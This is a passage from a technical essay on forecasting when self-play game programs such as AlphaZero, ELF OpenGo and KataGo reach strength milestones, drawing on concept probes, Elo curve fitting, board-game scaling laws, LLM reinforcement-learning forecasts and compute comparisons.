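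AlphaZero learned concepts on a very similar timeline in a second training run, but its choice of openings varied more between runs. In one Ruy Lopez position, two of four runs ended up strongly preferring a knight move called the Berlin Defence, and the other two a pawn move. The two moves are about equally good according to chess theory. An earlier run could therefore help forecast when AlphaZero would learn the main concepts, but not which of two equally good openings it would choose.

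A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present but doesn't show that the program uses it, and the probe may have found something that tends to accompany the concept. A failed probe may mean that the information is spread over too many activations for a simple formula to extract. Probe accuracy can also fall without any loss of skill. For example, probes for Stockfish's measure of material imbalance became less accurate in the later blocks after 100,000 steps, while AlphaZero kept improving. Probing also finds only the concepts that researchers think to look for.

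Later work adds little about when concepts emerge during training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that AlphaZero's network represents the bishop pair, the advantage of having both bishops, most clearly very late in training, but this observation comes from the earlier DeepMind data. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that human concepts fade in the deeper layers of a chess network, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also tracks concepts from layer to layer. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a finished version of Leela Chess Zero. The layer where a concept appears in a finished network doesn't show when the network learned it.

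### Tests of whether a program uses a concept

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. They addressed one weakness of probing by also testing what the program did. One basic concept in Hex is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

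Lovering and colleagues tested seven useful patterns, using positions that the program would win if it used the pattern correctly and lose otherwise. They ran these tests on checkpoints from throughout training. The program began to pass about halfway through training, and could use all seven patterns by the end. The full program, with search, improved before the network did on its own. Probe accuracy started to rise later than success in the tests, so a forecaster relying on probes would have noticed these skills late.

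The tests also included two patterns in which a player should leave certain cells empty, because filling them gains nothing. At the end of training, the program still wasted moves in such cells in a quarter of the tests. These mistakes often did no harm. AlphaZero's training rewards winning regardless of how many moves it takes, so wasted moves in a won game don't lower the program's Elo rating.

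Lovering and colleagues measured how often the correct move scored well above the average for all moves, even if another move scored higher. This share began to rise before the pass rate did, so it showed progress that the pass-or-fail tests missed, as partial credit does for arithmetic.

### Whether any skill gave early warning

A skill would give early warning of overall strength only if it predicted later Elo ratings better than early Elo ratings do. No skill measured in these studies clearly does this.

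ELF OpenGo still misread some ladders at a superhuman level, so ladder reading would have been a misleading guide to its overall strength. A Go teacher would reasonably take such mistakes as a sign of a weak player. Agreement with professional moves levelled off too early to be useful for predicting how strong the program would become.

AlphaZero learned the value of material and began to use king safety by about 32,000 training steps, long before it overtook Stockfish at 300,000 steps in DeepMind's original run. But any program that becomes competent at chess has to learn what the pieces are worth, so this early progress would show that training was working, but not whether the program would stop at the level of a club player or a world champion. The Elo rating was also climbing steeply at that point and already gave much the same information. In Hex, too, Elo rose at about the same time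 as the program learned to use the patterns. The early rise in the scores of correct moves is a better candidate for predicting strength, but Lovering and colleagues used it to study how concepts develop, not to forecast strength.

Testing whether a skill at an early checkpoint improves the forecast of final strength would require many runs that ended at different strengths. McGrath and colleagues compared concepts in two runs of the same system, and the four Hex networks that Lovering and colleagues studied had similar ratings, so neither study provides such a test.

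Someone who only wanted to know when a program would start beating the best humans may not have needed to track separate skills, because matches depend on overall strength. But they could not have learned from the Elo curve that ELF OpenGo would reach that level with unreliable ladder play, or that its ladder play would get worse when the learning rate fell. Anyone planning to rely on the program in a particular kind of position would have had to test it in such positions and repeat the test on later checkpoints.

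## Forecasting a milestone from early checkpoints

Since no separate skill clearly gave earlier warning than the Elo curve, a forecaster has to work from the curve itself. The aim is to use ratings from the first hours of a run to predict when it will pass an opponent such as AlphaGo Lee, or how strong it will be at the end. Finished plots make this look easier than it is, because anyone who has seen the end of a curve can find a formula that leads there. A fair test of a within-run forecast fixes four things before anyone looks at the later checkpoints:

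- the data, meaning the ratings of checkpoints saved before some hour t, and nothing later;
- the curve family, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off, and the rule for fitting it;
- the target, which is either the hour at which the run draws level with a named opponent or its rating at a stated later hour;
- the measure of error, in hours or Elo points, along with a simple forecast to beat, such as "the latest slope will continue".

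Published ratings can break the first condition without anyone noticing. BayesElo rates all the players in a tournament together, so the hour-10 rating on a finished plot may depend partly on games against checkpoints from hour 60. A strict test would recompute the early ratings from early games alone.

The forecaster also needs a reference opponent rated on the same scale as the checkpoints. Early checkpoints are too weak to be placed on that scale through direct matches with the opponent. A checkpoint 1,750 Elo points below AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 24,000, so the forecaster has to link the two through players of intermediate strength, as DeepMind could with AlphaGo Fan and three older programs. If the checkpoints have played only each other, the forecaster can predict how much they will gain but not which other players they will beat. Knowing about planned changes to the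 run, such as cuts in the learning rate, also helps because they can change how quickly the rating rises.

### Two invented curves

Suppose that two runs have these ratings after t hours. The numbers are invented.

A = 4,400 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

B = 3,600 × (1 − e^(−t/15))

The first number in each formula is the ceiling, the rating that the run approaches but never reaches. The number that divides t sets how fast the run approaches it. The distance to the ceiling shrinks to 37% of its size every 20 hours in run A and every 15 hours in run B.

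| Hour | Run A | Run B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 613 | 653 | −40 |
| 5 | 973 | 1,020 | −47 |
| 12 | 1,985 | 1,982 | +3 |
| 24 | 3,075 | 2,873 | +202 |
| 38 | 3,742 | 3,314 | +428 |
| 60 | 4,181 | 3,534 | +647 |

The two runs stay within 50 points of each other for the first 12 hours, and run B is ahead for most of that time. Run A passes AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 just before hour 38, but run B never does, however long it trains.

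At hour 12, the only sign that the runs have different ceilings is how much each has slowed down. A is gaining 121 points an hour and B is gaining 108. With perfect data, that difference would be enough to tell the ceilings apart. If a run saved a checkpoint every 22 minutes and each rating had an independent error of 17 points, as in a 400-game match, a fit at hour 12 would estimate A's ceiling with a standard error of about 160 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a ceiling of 4,400 from one of 3,600.

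But that calculation assumes the forecaster knows the exact family of curves and that the errors are independent. A third curve, 3,600 × (1 − e^(−t/15.3)), stays within about 30 points of run A for 12 hours and also never reaches AlphaGo Lee. A small error shared by neighbouring ratings, or a real curve that differs slightly from the formula, could therefore lead the forecaster to predict wrongly that a run will never reach AlphaGo Lee, and playing more test games would not fix either problem.

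A milestone is harder to forecast when it is close to the run's ceiling. Run A reaches 2,500 points at hour 16.8 and run B at hour 17.8, so at hour 12 a forecaster could predict that milestone to within about an hour without knowing which run it was. AlphaGo Lee's rating is 85% of the way to A's ceiling and above B's ceiling, which means B never reaches it, so forecasting that milestone is mostly a matter of guessing the ceiling.

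### AlphaGo Zero's three-day run

Two ratings from AlphaGo Zero's three-day run are known fairly well: 3,739 at hour 36, from Silver and colleagues, and about 4,350 at hour 72, from Uberdude's reading of the plot. A forecaster who expected the second half of the run to add as much as the first would have predicted a final rating above 7,400, more than 3,000 points too high.

A curve that levels off does much better, but only because it is fitted to the last point. The curve through both points has a ceiling of about 4,470 if the run started at a rating of 0 and about 4,400 if it started at −4,000, so the starting rating hardly matters. The ceiling is more sensitive to the reading at 72 hours. If that reading is off by up to 100 points in either direction, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 4,290 to 4,620.

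A curve with no ceiling, in which the rating rises by a fixed amount each time the training time doubles, also fits the same two points. The rating rose by about 610 points between hours 36 and 72, so on this curve it would have risen by another 610 by hour 144 and passed AlphaGo Master's 4,858 after about 128 hours. The curve that levels off would never have reached AlphaGo Master. DeepMind stopped the run at 72 hours and used a larger network for the 40-day run, so nobody knows which curve would have been closer.

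A real forecast at hour 24 would have needed readings from the steep part of the plot, where they are least reliable. When a run gains 100 points an hour, misreading the time by half an hour puts the rating off by 50 points. The table uses run A from the invented example, which resembles the curve fitted to AlphaGo Zero with a start at 0, to show how much such errors matter. It assumes that a forecaster has exact readings at hours 8 and 24 and an imperfect one at hour 16, and fits all three with a curve that levels off.

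| Reading at hour 16 | Fitted ceiling | Forecast for passing AlphaGo Lee |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points too low | about 7,760 | hour 32 |
| 50 points too low | about 5,310 | hour 34 |
| Exact | 4,400 | hour 38 |
| 50 points too high | about 3,940 | hour 46 |
| 100 points too high | about 3,660 | never |

Readings from DeepMind's plots can be off by one or two hundred points, so outsiders can't use them to test whether a forecast at hour 24 would have worked. DeepMind could easily have run this test, since it had ratings from about 65 iterations by then.

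### KataGo's first two days

KataGo, an open run, allows a small test. Wu trained shortened versions of it for about two days, each with one technique removed. Wu's paper gives each version's final rating and how many times longer it took than the main run to reach that rating. For example, the version without global pooling, which lets the network combine information from the whole board, reached 1,153 after 2.5 billion network evaluations. That took 1.6 times as long as the main run, so the main run must have reached 1,153 after about 1.56 billion evaluations. The six shortened versions and the main run's rating give seven points on the main run's curve.

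| Network evaluations (billions) | Main run's rating |
|---|---|
| 1.52 | 1,139 |
| 1.56 | 1,153 |
| 1.61 | 1,168 |
| 1.82 | 1,242 |
| 1.92 | 1,255 |
| 2.00 | 1,276 |
| 2.50 | 1,329 |

The test is to fit the first six ratings and predict the seventh, after 25% more compute. The target is a rating instead of a milestone because the scale isn't linked to AlphaGo Lee or to human players. The published factors are rounded to two decimals, which shifts the ratings by about 2 points. Wu also calls the factors approximate, and the ratings contain match noise.

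| Curve family | Largest miss on the six points | Prediction at 2.5 billion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12 | 1,425 | +96 |
| Fixed gain per doubling of computing | 10 | 1,391 | +62 |
| Levels off at a ceiling | 7 | 1,348 | +19 |

All three families fit the six points closely, and all three predict too high a rating. A forecaster using the second family would have expected KataGo to reach 1,329 after another 0.21 billion evaluations, but it took 0.5 billion, more than twice as many. An error of 62 points is still modest for a program that had started from random play two days before, so the forecast would have been good enough for someone who needed only a rough idea of the next half day.

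The curve that levels off predicts best over short ranges, but its ceiling of about 1,420 is only 90 points above KataGo's rating after two days. According to Wu, even the shortened runs were about as strong as human professionals by then. The main run continued for another 17 days and finished ahead of ELF OpenGo's final model, so the fitted ceiling would have been far too low for the end of the run.

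KataGo's network grew during training, which makes it harder to forecast later strength from early checkpoints. It started with 6 blocks and moved to 10, 15 and finally 20 blocks after about 0.75, 1.75 and 7.5 days. A strength ceiling fitted to the 10-block network's results can't be expected to hold for the 20-block network. In one of Wu's comparison runs, which used 600 simulations on every move, strength jumped when the network grew. Wu suspects that the smaller network had overfitted to its early training games. The ratings of checkpoints from before the switch would have given a forecaster no sign of the jump.

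In Wu's shortened runs, removing global pooling made little difference early in training, but after two days the version without it was 176 points behind the main run. Two other techniques showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. After a few hours, there would have been little reason to prefer the versions with these techniques to those without them.

### Scaling laws for board games

Fitting curves to many runs at once gives a forecaster more evidence. A scaling law is a formula that relates performance to the resources used, such as computation or network size. Most scaling laws for games compare separate runs, so they help forecast one run from others, but they also provide evidence about which families of curves are realistic.

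Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from a single layer with one neuron to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 checkpoints and had the checkpoints for each board size play each other, with 1,024 games per pair. The training took about 500 GPU-hours.

Hex on these boards has an advantage that Go lacks, because an existing program, MoHex, plays it perfectly. Jones set MoHex's rating to 0 on every board, so the ceiling was known in advance. For each amount of computing, Jones then took the best rating that any network had reached. Between random and perfect play, these best ratings follow a simple formula:

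Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the width of the board. By this formula, perfect play takes about 2.4 × 10^15 operations on an 8 by 8 board and about seven times as many, 1.6 × 10^16, on a 9 by 9 board. Ten times the computing adds about 500 Elo points, and doubling it adds about 150, which corresponds to a 70% score against the player trained with half as much.

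Jones tested the formula as a forecast by fitting it only to the smaller boards and comparing its predictions with the results on larger ones. The error was small and fell steeply as Jones added boards to the fit. Performance also rose smoothly with compute, without spikes that might have marked a sudden insight.

This is good evidence that results from a game that needs little computing can predict results from one that needs more, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two invented curves. The formula describes the best result from many networks, while each run rises in an S-shape and levels off at its own plateau. Jones also knew the rating of perfect play, which nobody knows for 19 by 19 Go, and could not test boards larger than 9 by 9 because MoHex does not play those perfectly. The slope is somewhat uncertain too. To check whether cycles among the programs had distorted it, Jones rated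 the networks again by their results against a single strong opponent, and the gain from ten times the computing rose from 510 points to 600.

Jones also measured how far training can replace search. On the 9 by 9 board, a program with ten times the training needed about one fifteenth of the search to play equally well, down to a minimum of essentially no search. For example, a program that needed 64 simulations per move to match an opponent would need only four or five after ten times the training. A forecaster might therefore give an early checkpoint 15 times the search to preview how the same run would play after ten times the training. But Jones measured this trade-off across networks of different sizes, so it may not hold within a single run.

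The size of the gain varies from game to game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style programs for Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate part of the board after each move. They varied the width of the network from 4 to 256 neurons per layer and repeated each training run six times. They describe strength by the quantity behind the Elo rating, 10^(R/400), and found that it grows as a power of the resources used:

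strength ∝ N^0.88 (network size) and strength ∝ C^0.55 (computing)

The first law applies to networks trained until more training no longer helps, and the second to networks of the best size for the available computing. The exponents are for Connect Four, and those for Pentago are almost identical. Multiplying an exponent by 400 gives the Elo gain from a tenfold increase, so ten times the network size adds about 350 points and ten times the computing about 220. The gain from computing is less than half of what Jones found in Hex, which would correspond to an exponent of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but they suggest the choice of game or Jones's use of networks that were deeper as well as wider.

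A forecaster who applied the Hex slope to Connect Four would have expected more than twice the real gain. One who stopped every run early and extrapolated to larger networks would also have underestimated their eventual strength. Larger networks were already better early in training, and the relation between size and strength was already a straight line on the Elo scale, but its slope was lower than it later became.

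In both games the trend held until the programs came close to perfect play, then flattened. Neumann and Gros confirmed this reason in Connect Four by comparing their networks with a perfect solver and finding that the largest were within 10 Elo points of it.

Neumann and Gros also compared their law for the best network size with DeepMind's programs. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fall far below the extended line, so their networks were much smaller than the law recommends for the amount of computing DeepMind used. If the law carried over to Go, networks up to a hundred times larger could have reached a higher rating in the same training time. Neumann and Gros point to the long, nearly flat ends of DeepMind's training curves as a possible sign of this. They also caution that Go is a much larger game and that DeepMind used a different type of network, so the law may not apply to these programs.

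Neumann and Gros later found a clearer failure when they trained similar programs on checkers and Oware. Strength rose steadily with network size up to a point, then fell. Oware programs with other training settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the limit. The decline accompanied the forgetting of early-game positions in Oware described in the previous section. The law would have fitted the smaller networks well but wrongly predicted further gains for the larger ones. Neumann and Gros connect the decline to games that end with few pieces on the board, where the same late positions keep coming up. Go and chess don't have this property, so the same failure may be less likely there.

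### Language-model training

The largest tests of forecasting a training run's later results from its earlier ones come from reinforcement learning with language models. In reinforcement learning, which includes self-play, a program learns from rewards for its own attempts. Language models often attempt mathematics problems, and the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested whether the early part of such a run predicts the rest. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the project. Every 100 training steps they measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

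R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling and C is the compute used so far. M is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In their longest run, they fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. They also used a larger model's first 16,000 GPU-hours to forecast its results at 45,000, and the forecast was again close. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other.

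The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the family of curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice in scaling studies, to the same first half of the longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or every answer correct. When they left out the results from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the prediction fell to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 with or without those results. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to later results alone, which a forecaster would not yet have had.

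These successful forecasts started late in the runs. By the fitted formula, the longest run had already made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours, so the data used for the forecast included most of the curve's bend. The invented run A reaches the same fraction of its ceiling at hour 53, about 15 hours after it passes AlphaGo Lee. Khatri and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a forecaster can predict the last part of a stable run, but a forecast of a Go milestone would usually have to be made earlier. A pass rate also can't exceed 1, whereas an Elo rating has no known upper limit in Go.

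Early results did not reliably predict which training method would end up best. A run with longer answers needed 11,272 GPU-hours to make half of its gain, compared with 2,542 for the standard run, but it had a higher ceiling (0.645 compared with 0.610). Smaller batches also looked better at first and fell behind later. Khatri and colleagues could often identify the method that would end up best by comparing fitted ceilings instead of current scores.

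Their method does not work for unstable runs. One of their early versions broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the S-shaped curve cannot represent a collapse. Runs usually became unstable once 10 to 15% of the answers were so long that the software had to cut them off, so a measurement like this may tell a forecaster more about a run at risk of collapse than the curve does.

A more recent experiment closely matches the two invented curves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model twice, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. They fitted two families of curves to the first 200 steps of each run. One was the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues, and the other had no ceiling and rose by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute. Both fitted those steps very closely and were often almost indistinguishable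 there.

Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, using nearly twice the computing. The mathematics run kept rising and stayed closer to the curve with no ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off, as the S-shaped curve had predicted. Neither formula was right for both runs, and one could not tell from the quality of the early fit which to choose. They also derived an explanation from a simplified mathematical model of training, in which both formulas closely approximate a short stretch of the true curve. A good fit over that stretch is therefore weak evidence for either formula.

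Forecast accuracy also depends on what is being predicted. Forecasts for mathematics tests were reliable in both runs, while those for programming and planning tests were less so. Averages over many tests were steadier than results on single tests. A Go program's Elo rating is also a kind of average over many skills, which may be one reason it is easier to extrapolate than, say, a curve of ladder mistakes.

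### Forecasts made in advance

Few of these results are forecasts in the strict sense. Jones fitted laws to runs that had already finished, as did Neumann and Gros. Jones's test on larger boards is stricter than an ordinary fit, but Jones already had all the results when choosing the formula and tried several others first. Khatri et al. and Cheng et al. come closer to forecasting, because they continued training beyond the results they had fitted. Even so, Khatri et al. chose the S-shaped curve partly because it had worked better than the power law, and they decided where to start the fit by trial and error.

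None of the five Go projects seems to have published a forecast of its own milestones. DeepMind's surprise that AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours suggests that it had not expected this so soon. The Leela Zero project estimated that repeating DeepMind's training on ordinary hardware would take 1,700 years, but that estimate doesn't include a date for matching any opponent's strength. Wu suspected that several of KataGo's techniques would become more valuable beyond the two days that the shortened runs lasted, but gave no ratings or dates.

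DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero before the two runs it published, so it was in a much better position to forecast than its published plots suggest. A finished run with similar settings shows roughly where the curve bends and how high it goes, which early checkpoints reveal least. Khatri and colleagues' three repeats had closely matching ceilings, which suggests that such a run can be a useful guide if training is stable and the settings stay the same.

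## Wall-clock time, compute and better methods

A finished run predicts the next one well only if the two use similar hardware and methods. The five Go projects differed greatly in both. ELF OpenGo ran on about 75 times as many chips as KataGo, yet KataGo reached the same strength with about a fiftieth of the compute. A project can look fast or slow depending on whether we measure training in hours, steps or chip-years.

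### Hours, steps and chip-years

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Throughout those hours, 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generated self-play games, for a total of 20,000 chip-hours, or 2.3 chip-years. The table lists chip-years for the other runs, calculated the same way. It excludes the chips that trained AlphaZero's and ELF OpenGo's networks, which would add less than 2%.

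| Run | Milestone | Time | Training steps | Chip-years to milestone | Chip-years for whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 300,000 | 2.3 (TPU) | 5.1 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | 110,000 | 1.1 (TPU) | 6.8 |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017 preprint) | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 165,000 | 4.6 (TPU) | 19 |
| AlphaZero, Go (2018 paper) | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 74,000 | 17 (TPU) | 178 |
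| ELF OpenGo | Its own final model | 13–14 days | 1.29 million | 74 (GPU) | 88 |
| KataGo | ELF OpenGo's final model | 19 days | 3.7 million | 1.4 (GPU) | 1.4 |

Leela Zero has no row because volunteers trained it over several years on whatever hardware they owned. Wu estimates that KataGo was at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, but the estimate is rough, partly because Leela Zero had early bugs and used games from ELF OpenGo.

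The runs rank differently by hours than by training steps. In the 2018 paper, Go was by far AlphaZero's slowest game in hours but its quickest in steps. AlphaZero played about 200 games of Go per training step, compared with 63 games of chess, and each game of Go took about eleven times as much chip time. A training step in Go therefore took about 35 times as long as one in chess.

KataGo took more hours and more training steps than ELF OpenGo but used far fewer chip-years. Each of its steps used only 256 positions, so its 3.7 million steps covered fewer than a billion positions, compared with about 2.6 billion for ELF OpenGo.

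People who describe these programs tend to quote wall-clock training time. For example, *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) mentions that AlphaZero's chess training took only 9 hours, and contrasts AlphaGo Zero's 40 days with the months that earlier research had taken, though it adds that AlphaGo Zero had state-of-the-art hardware.

Adding chips shortens training, up to a point. KataGo's run would take about six hours if its computation were spread perfectly over ELF OpenGo's 2,000 GPUs. In practice it would take longer, because training steps have to happen in sequence and a slow game delays the data it produces. A laboratory can turn a forecast in chip-years into a date because it knows how many chips it has, but an outsider without that number can't, even if the forecast is perfect.

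### TPU-years and GPU-years

Published compute totals for AlphaZero's Go run differ. Wu estimates about 41 TPU-years, which is equivalent to 5,000 TPUs running for three days. But Silver and colleagues report that the run took 13 days, which with the same number of TPUs comes to 178 TPU-years. The three-day figure may come from AlphaGo Zero's shorter run.

The number of games supports the higher total. According to Tian and colleagues, one of AlphaGo Zero's TPU workers played 2.5 moves a second with 1,600 simulations per move, so an AlphaZero worker with 800 simulations should play about five moves a second. If a game lasts 200 moves, 5,000 of these workers would finish 450,000 games an hour. AlphaZero's 140 million games in 13 days average 449,000 an hour. Playing them in three days would have required the chips to run more than four times as fast.

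DeepMind never said how many chips generated AlphaGo Zero's games, but if each worker used one TPU, the same arithmetic gives about 12 TPU-years for the three-day run.

The sources give different rates for converting TPU-years to GPU-years. Silver and colleagues describe a first-generation TPU as roughly as fast at running a network as a Titan V, a GPU of the time, though they add that the two designs are not directly comparable. Tian and colleagues report about one move a second for their V100 GPUs, compared with 2.5 for the TPU. They also cite an image-recognition benchmark in which one TPU matched eight V100s, though that test measured training speed, not play. Depending on the rate, the 17 TPU-years AlphaZero took to reach AlphaGo Lee's level could equal between 17 and 137 GPU-years.

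Software also affects how much work a chip does. A GPU wastes most of its capacity if it evaluates one position at a time. Tian and colleagues therefore ran 32 self-play workers on each GPU and evaluated up to 128 positions together. Throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of positions evaluated together, up to 16, and more slowly after that.

ELF OpenGo and KataGo both used V100s, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on an exchange rate.

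### AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaZero's procedures compared

The way a project organises self-play can greatly affect playing strength, even on identical hardware. Tian and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch for 12 hours each, the first with AlphaGo Zero's procedure and the second with AlphaZero's. The second network won their match 100–0.

In their version of AlphaGo Zero's procedure, the server waits for a set number of games from the current network, trains for 1,000 minibatches and then sends the new checkpoint to be tested. If the checkpoint passes, the self-play workers discard their unfinished games and start again with the new network. AlphaZero's procedure has no such test and no waiting, and games in progress continue with the latest checkpoint.

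Removing the waits let Tian and colleagues generate more than five times as many self-play games on the same machines. It also raised the number of games per minibatch by about half, which helps prevent overfitting. They found that training suffered when this ratio fell well below ten, and they put it at 7 for AlphaGo Zero, 13 for ELF OpenGo and 30 for AlphaZero. One drawback is that several checkpoints may play parts of the same game. They found that this did little harm, and the training data already mixed games from more than 25 checkpoints.

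The 100–0 result probably exaggerates the advantage that DeepMind gained. Discarding unfinished games was especially wasteful for ELF OpenGo because its games took an hour, while games on DeepMind's TPUs were quicker. The test also covered only the first 12 hours of training with a 5-block network, and a procedure that is ahead at that stage may not produce the stronger program in the end.

According to its preprint, AlphaZero took eight hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, although Tian and colleagues write that it matched the three-day AlphaGo Zero in that time. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, four and a half times as long. That difference could come from the number of chips as easily as from the procedure.

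### How KataGo cut the cost

KataGo kept the self-play loop and made each GPU-hour count for more. Wu tested six changes.

KataGo varies the size of its search from move to move because the network's two outputs benefit from conflicting settings. The estimate of who will win, v, is trained on only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The move probabilities, p, are trained on the search results, and a short search seldom finds much that p had not already predicted. KataGo therefore makes a full search of 600 simulations on a random quarter of turns and a fast search of 100 on the rest, and trains only on the full searches. Four turns take 900 simulations on average instead of 2,400, so games need much less compute, but producing each search used to train p takes an average of 900 simulations instead of 600. After two days, Wu raised the two sizes to 1,000 and 200. In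 short test runs, varying the search size beat fixed searches of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 simulations.

Another change makes the search give unlikely moves a fair trial. The random noise at the top of the search tree sometimes draws attention to a good move that the network had overlooked. But if the first evaluation of the move is poor, the search drops it. KataGo forces every move that has received any simulations to receive at least

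n = √(2 × P × N)

where P is the move's probability after adding noise and N is the total number of simulations so far. With P = 0.03 and N = 600, the minimum is √36 = 6. Most of these moves really are bad, and the network shouldn't learn to play them. Before recording the result, KataGo subtracts the forced simulations again, but stops if the search would have chosen the move without being forced. It also removes any move left with a single simulation. Wu calls this second step policy target pruning.

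KataGo changes the network by adding global pooling to two or three of its blocks. Alongside the usual convolutional layers, these blocks compute the average and maximum of certain features over the whole board and feed them back to every point. This helps in Go because distant parts of the board can affect each other. For example, the rule against repeating a position may force a player to make a threat elsewhere before recapturing a stone. Strong players also choose safer moves when they are ahead, and knowing who is ahead requires a view of the whole board.

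KataGo's network also predicts the opponent's reply, though KataGo never uses this prediction to choose a move. Training on it makes the network less likely to learn accidental features of its games and takes almost no extra compute.

The largest measured gain came from training the network to predict the final score and who will own each point. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone shows that the evaluation was wrong, but not where. When the network also predicts ownership, the errors are concentrated in that corner. Wu suggests that, in general, when a result depends on several smaller outcomes, predicting those outcomes as well is likely to help.

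Finally, KataGo receives some Go knowledge as input. This includes the number of empty points next to each group of stones, up to three, and the areas that the opponent can't capture even if their owner keeps passing. The input also marks the stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, so KataGo doesn't have to work out these sequences, which ELF OpenGo never fully mastered. The same group of changes includes two small adjustments to the end of the game.

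The factors in the table come from Wu's two-day runs, each with one technique removed. Each factor is how many times as much self-play compute that run needed as the main run to reach the same rating.

| Change | Specific to Go? | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the search size | No | 1.37 |
| Forced simulations with pruned targets | No | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | No | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 |
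| Predicting ownership and score | Yes | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and endings | Yes | 1.55 |
| **Product** | | **9.1** |

The factors for the four general methods multiply to about 3.6, and those for the two Go-specific methods to about 2.6. Multiplying them assumes the methods work independently, which nobody tested. Wu thinks the combined factor of 9.1 is an underestimate because several methods were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. The search comparison may also understate the saving, since ELF OpenGo used 1,600 simulations on every move, far more than any fixed number Wu tried.

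The product doesn't include the savings from starting with a small network and enlarging it in stages. KataGo trained the next, larger network on the same games as the current one and switched to it once its average loss had caught up with the current network's. Wu's formula takes computation to be proportional to the number of blocks times the square of their width. By that measure, evaluating a position with the 6-block network took about 1/24 as much computation as with the 20-block one. Over the whole run, growing the network probably reduced the computation needed for self-play by a factor of about 1.6.

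The measured savings still fall short of the fiftyfold total by a factor of three or more. Wu attributes some of the difference to infrastructure and implementation, but couldn't check this without the thousands of chips needed to reproduce ELF OpenGo's setup.

The next table shows KataGo's progress at each change of network. The ratings are relative to ELF OpenGo's final model with 1,600 simulations per move. The GPU-years are calculated using 20 GPUs for the first two days and 28 after that.

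| Day | Blocks | GPU-years so far | Rating against ELF OpenGo | Wu's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 0.04 | −1,276 | Strong or top amateur |
| 1.75 | 10 | 0.1 | −850 | Strong professional |
| 7.5 | 15 | 0.5 | −329 | Superhuman |
| 19 | 20 | 1.4 | +76 | Superhuman |

The descriptions are approximate because ELF OpenGo used far deeper search in its match against professionals. The comparison between KataGo and ELF OpenGo is more reliable. KataGo won 239 of 400 games when both programs used 1,600 simulations. In two 400-game matches with equal thinking time, it won 246 and 254 games.

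KataGo got some of its final strength from a cut in the learning rate. Wu reduced the rate to a tenth of its previous value on day 17.5, a day and a half before the end, to make the last network as strong as possible. A forecaster would have had to know about this cut to predict when KataGo would pass ELF OpenGo.

### KataGo's later runs

According to the KataGo project's history, its first run lasted seven days in February 2019, used up to 35 GPUs and ended at a "just barely superhuman" level. The 19-day run followed in May and June and passed that level after three and a half days. A third run, from December 2019 to June 2020, passed the 19-day run in 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs.

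These runs show how little the first day can reveal about a better method. The project rated networks from the second and third runs in the same pool of test games:

| Day | 2019 run (19 days) | 2020 run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −1,146 | −1,184 |
| 1.75 | −476 | −280 |
| 7.5 | 327 | 512 |

After 18 hours the improved run was slightly behind, though by too little to mean much. A day later it was almost 200 points ahead. Part of that lead may be because it used more GPUs during the first two days.

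The 2020 run lasted 157 training days and used about 18 GPU-years. The shape of its rating curve depends on the choice of time axis. Between days 15.5 and 38.5, the 20-block network gained about 15 points a day. Between days 47 and 117, the 40-block network gained 4 a day. On a linear time axis, the run seems to be nearing a plateau. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of training time has the same width, the curve is nearly straight, with a gain of about 250 points per doubling in the earlier period and 210 in the later one.

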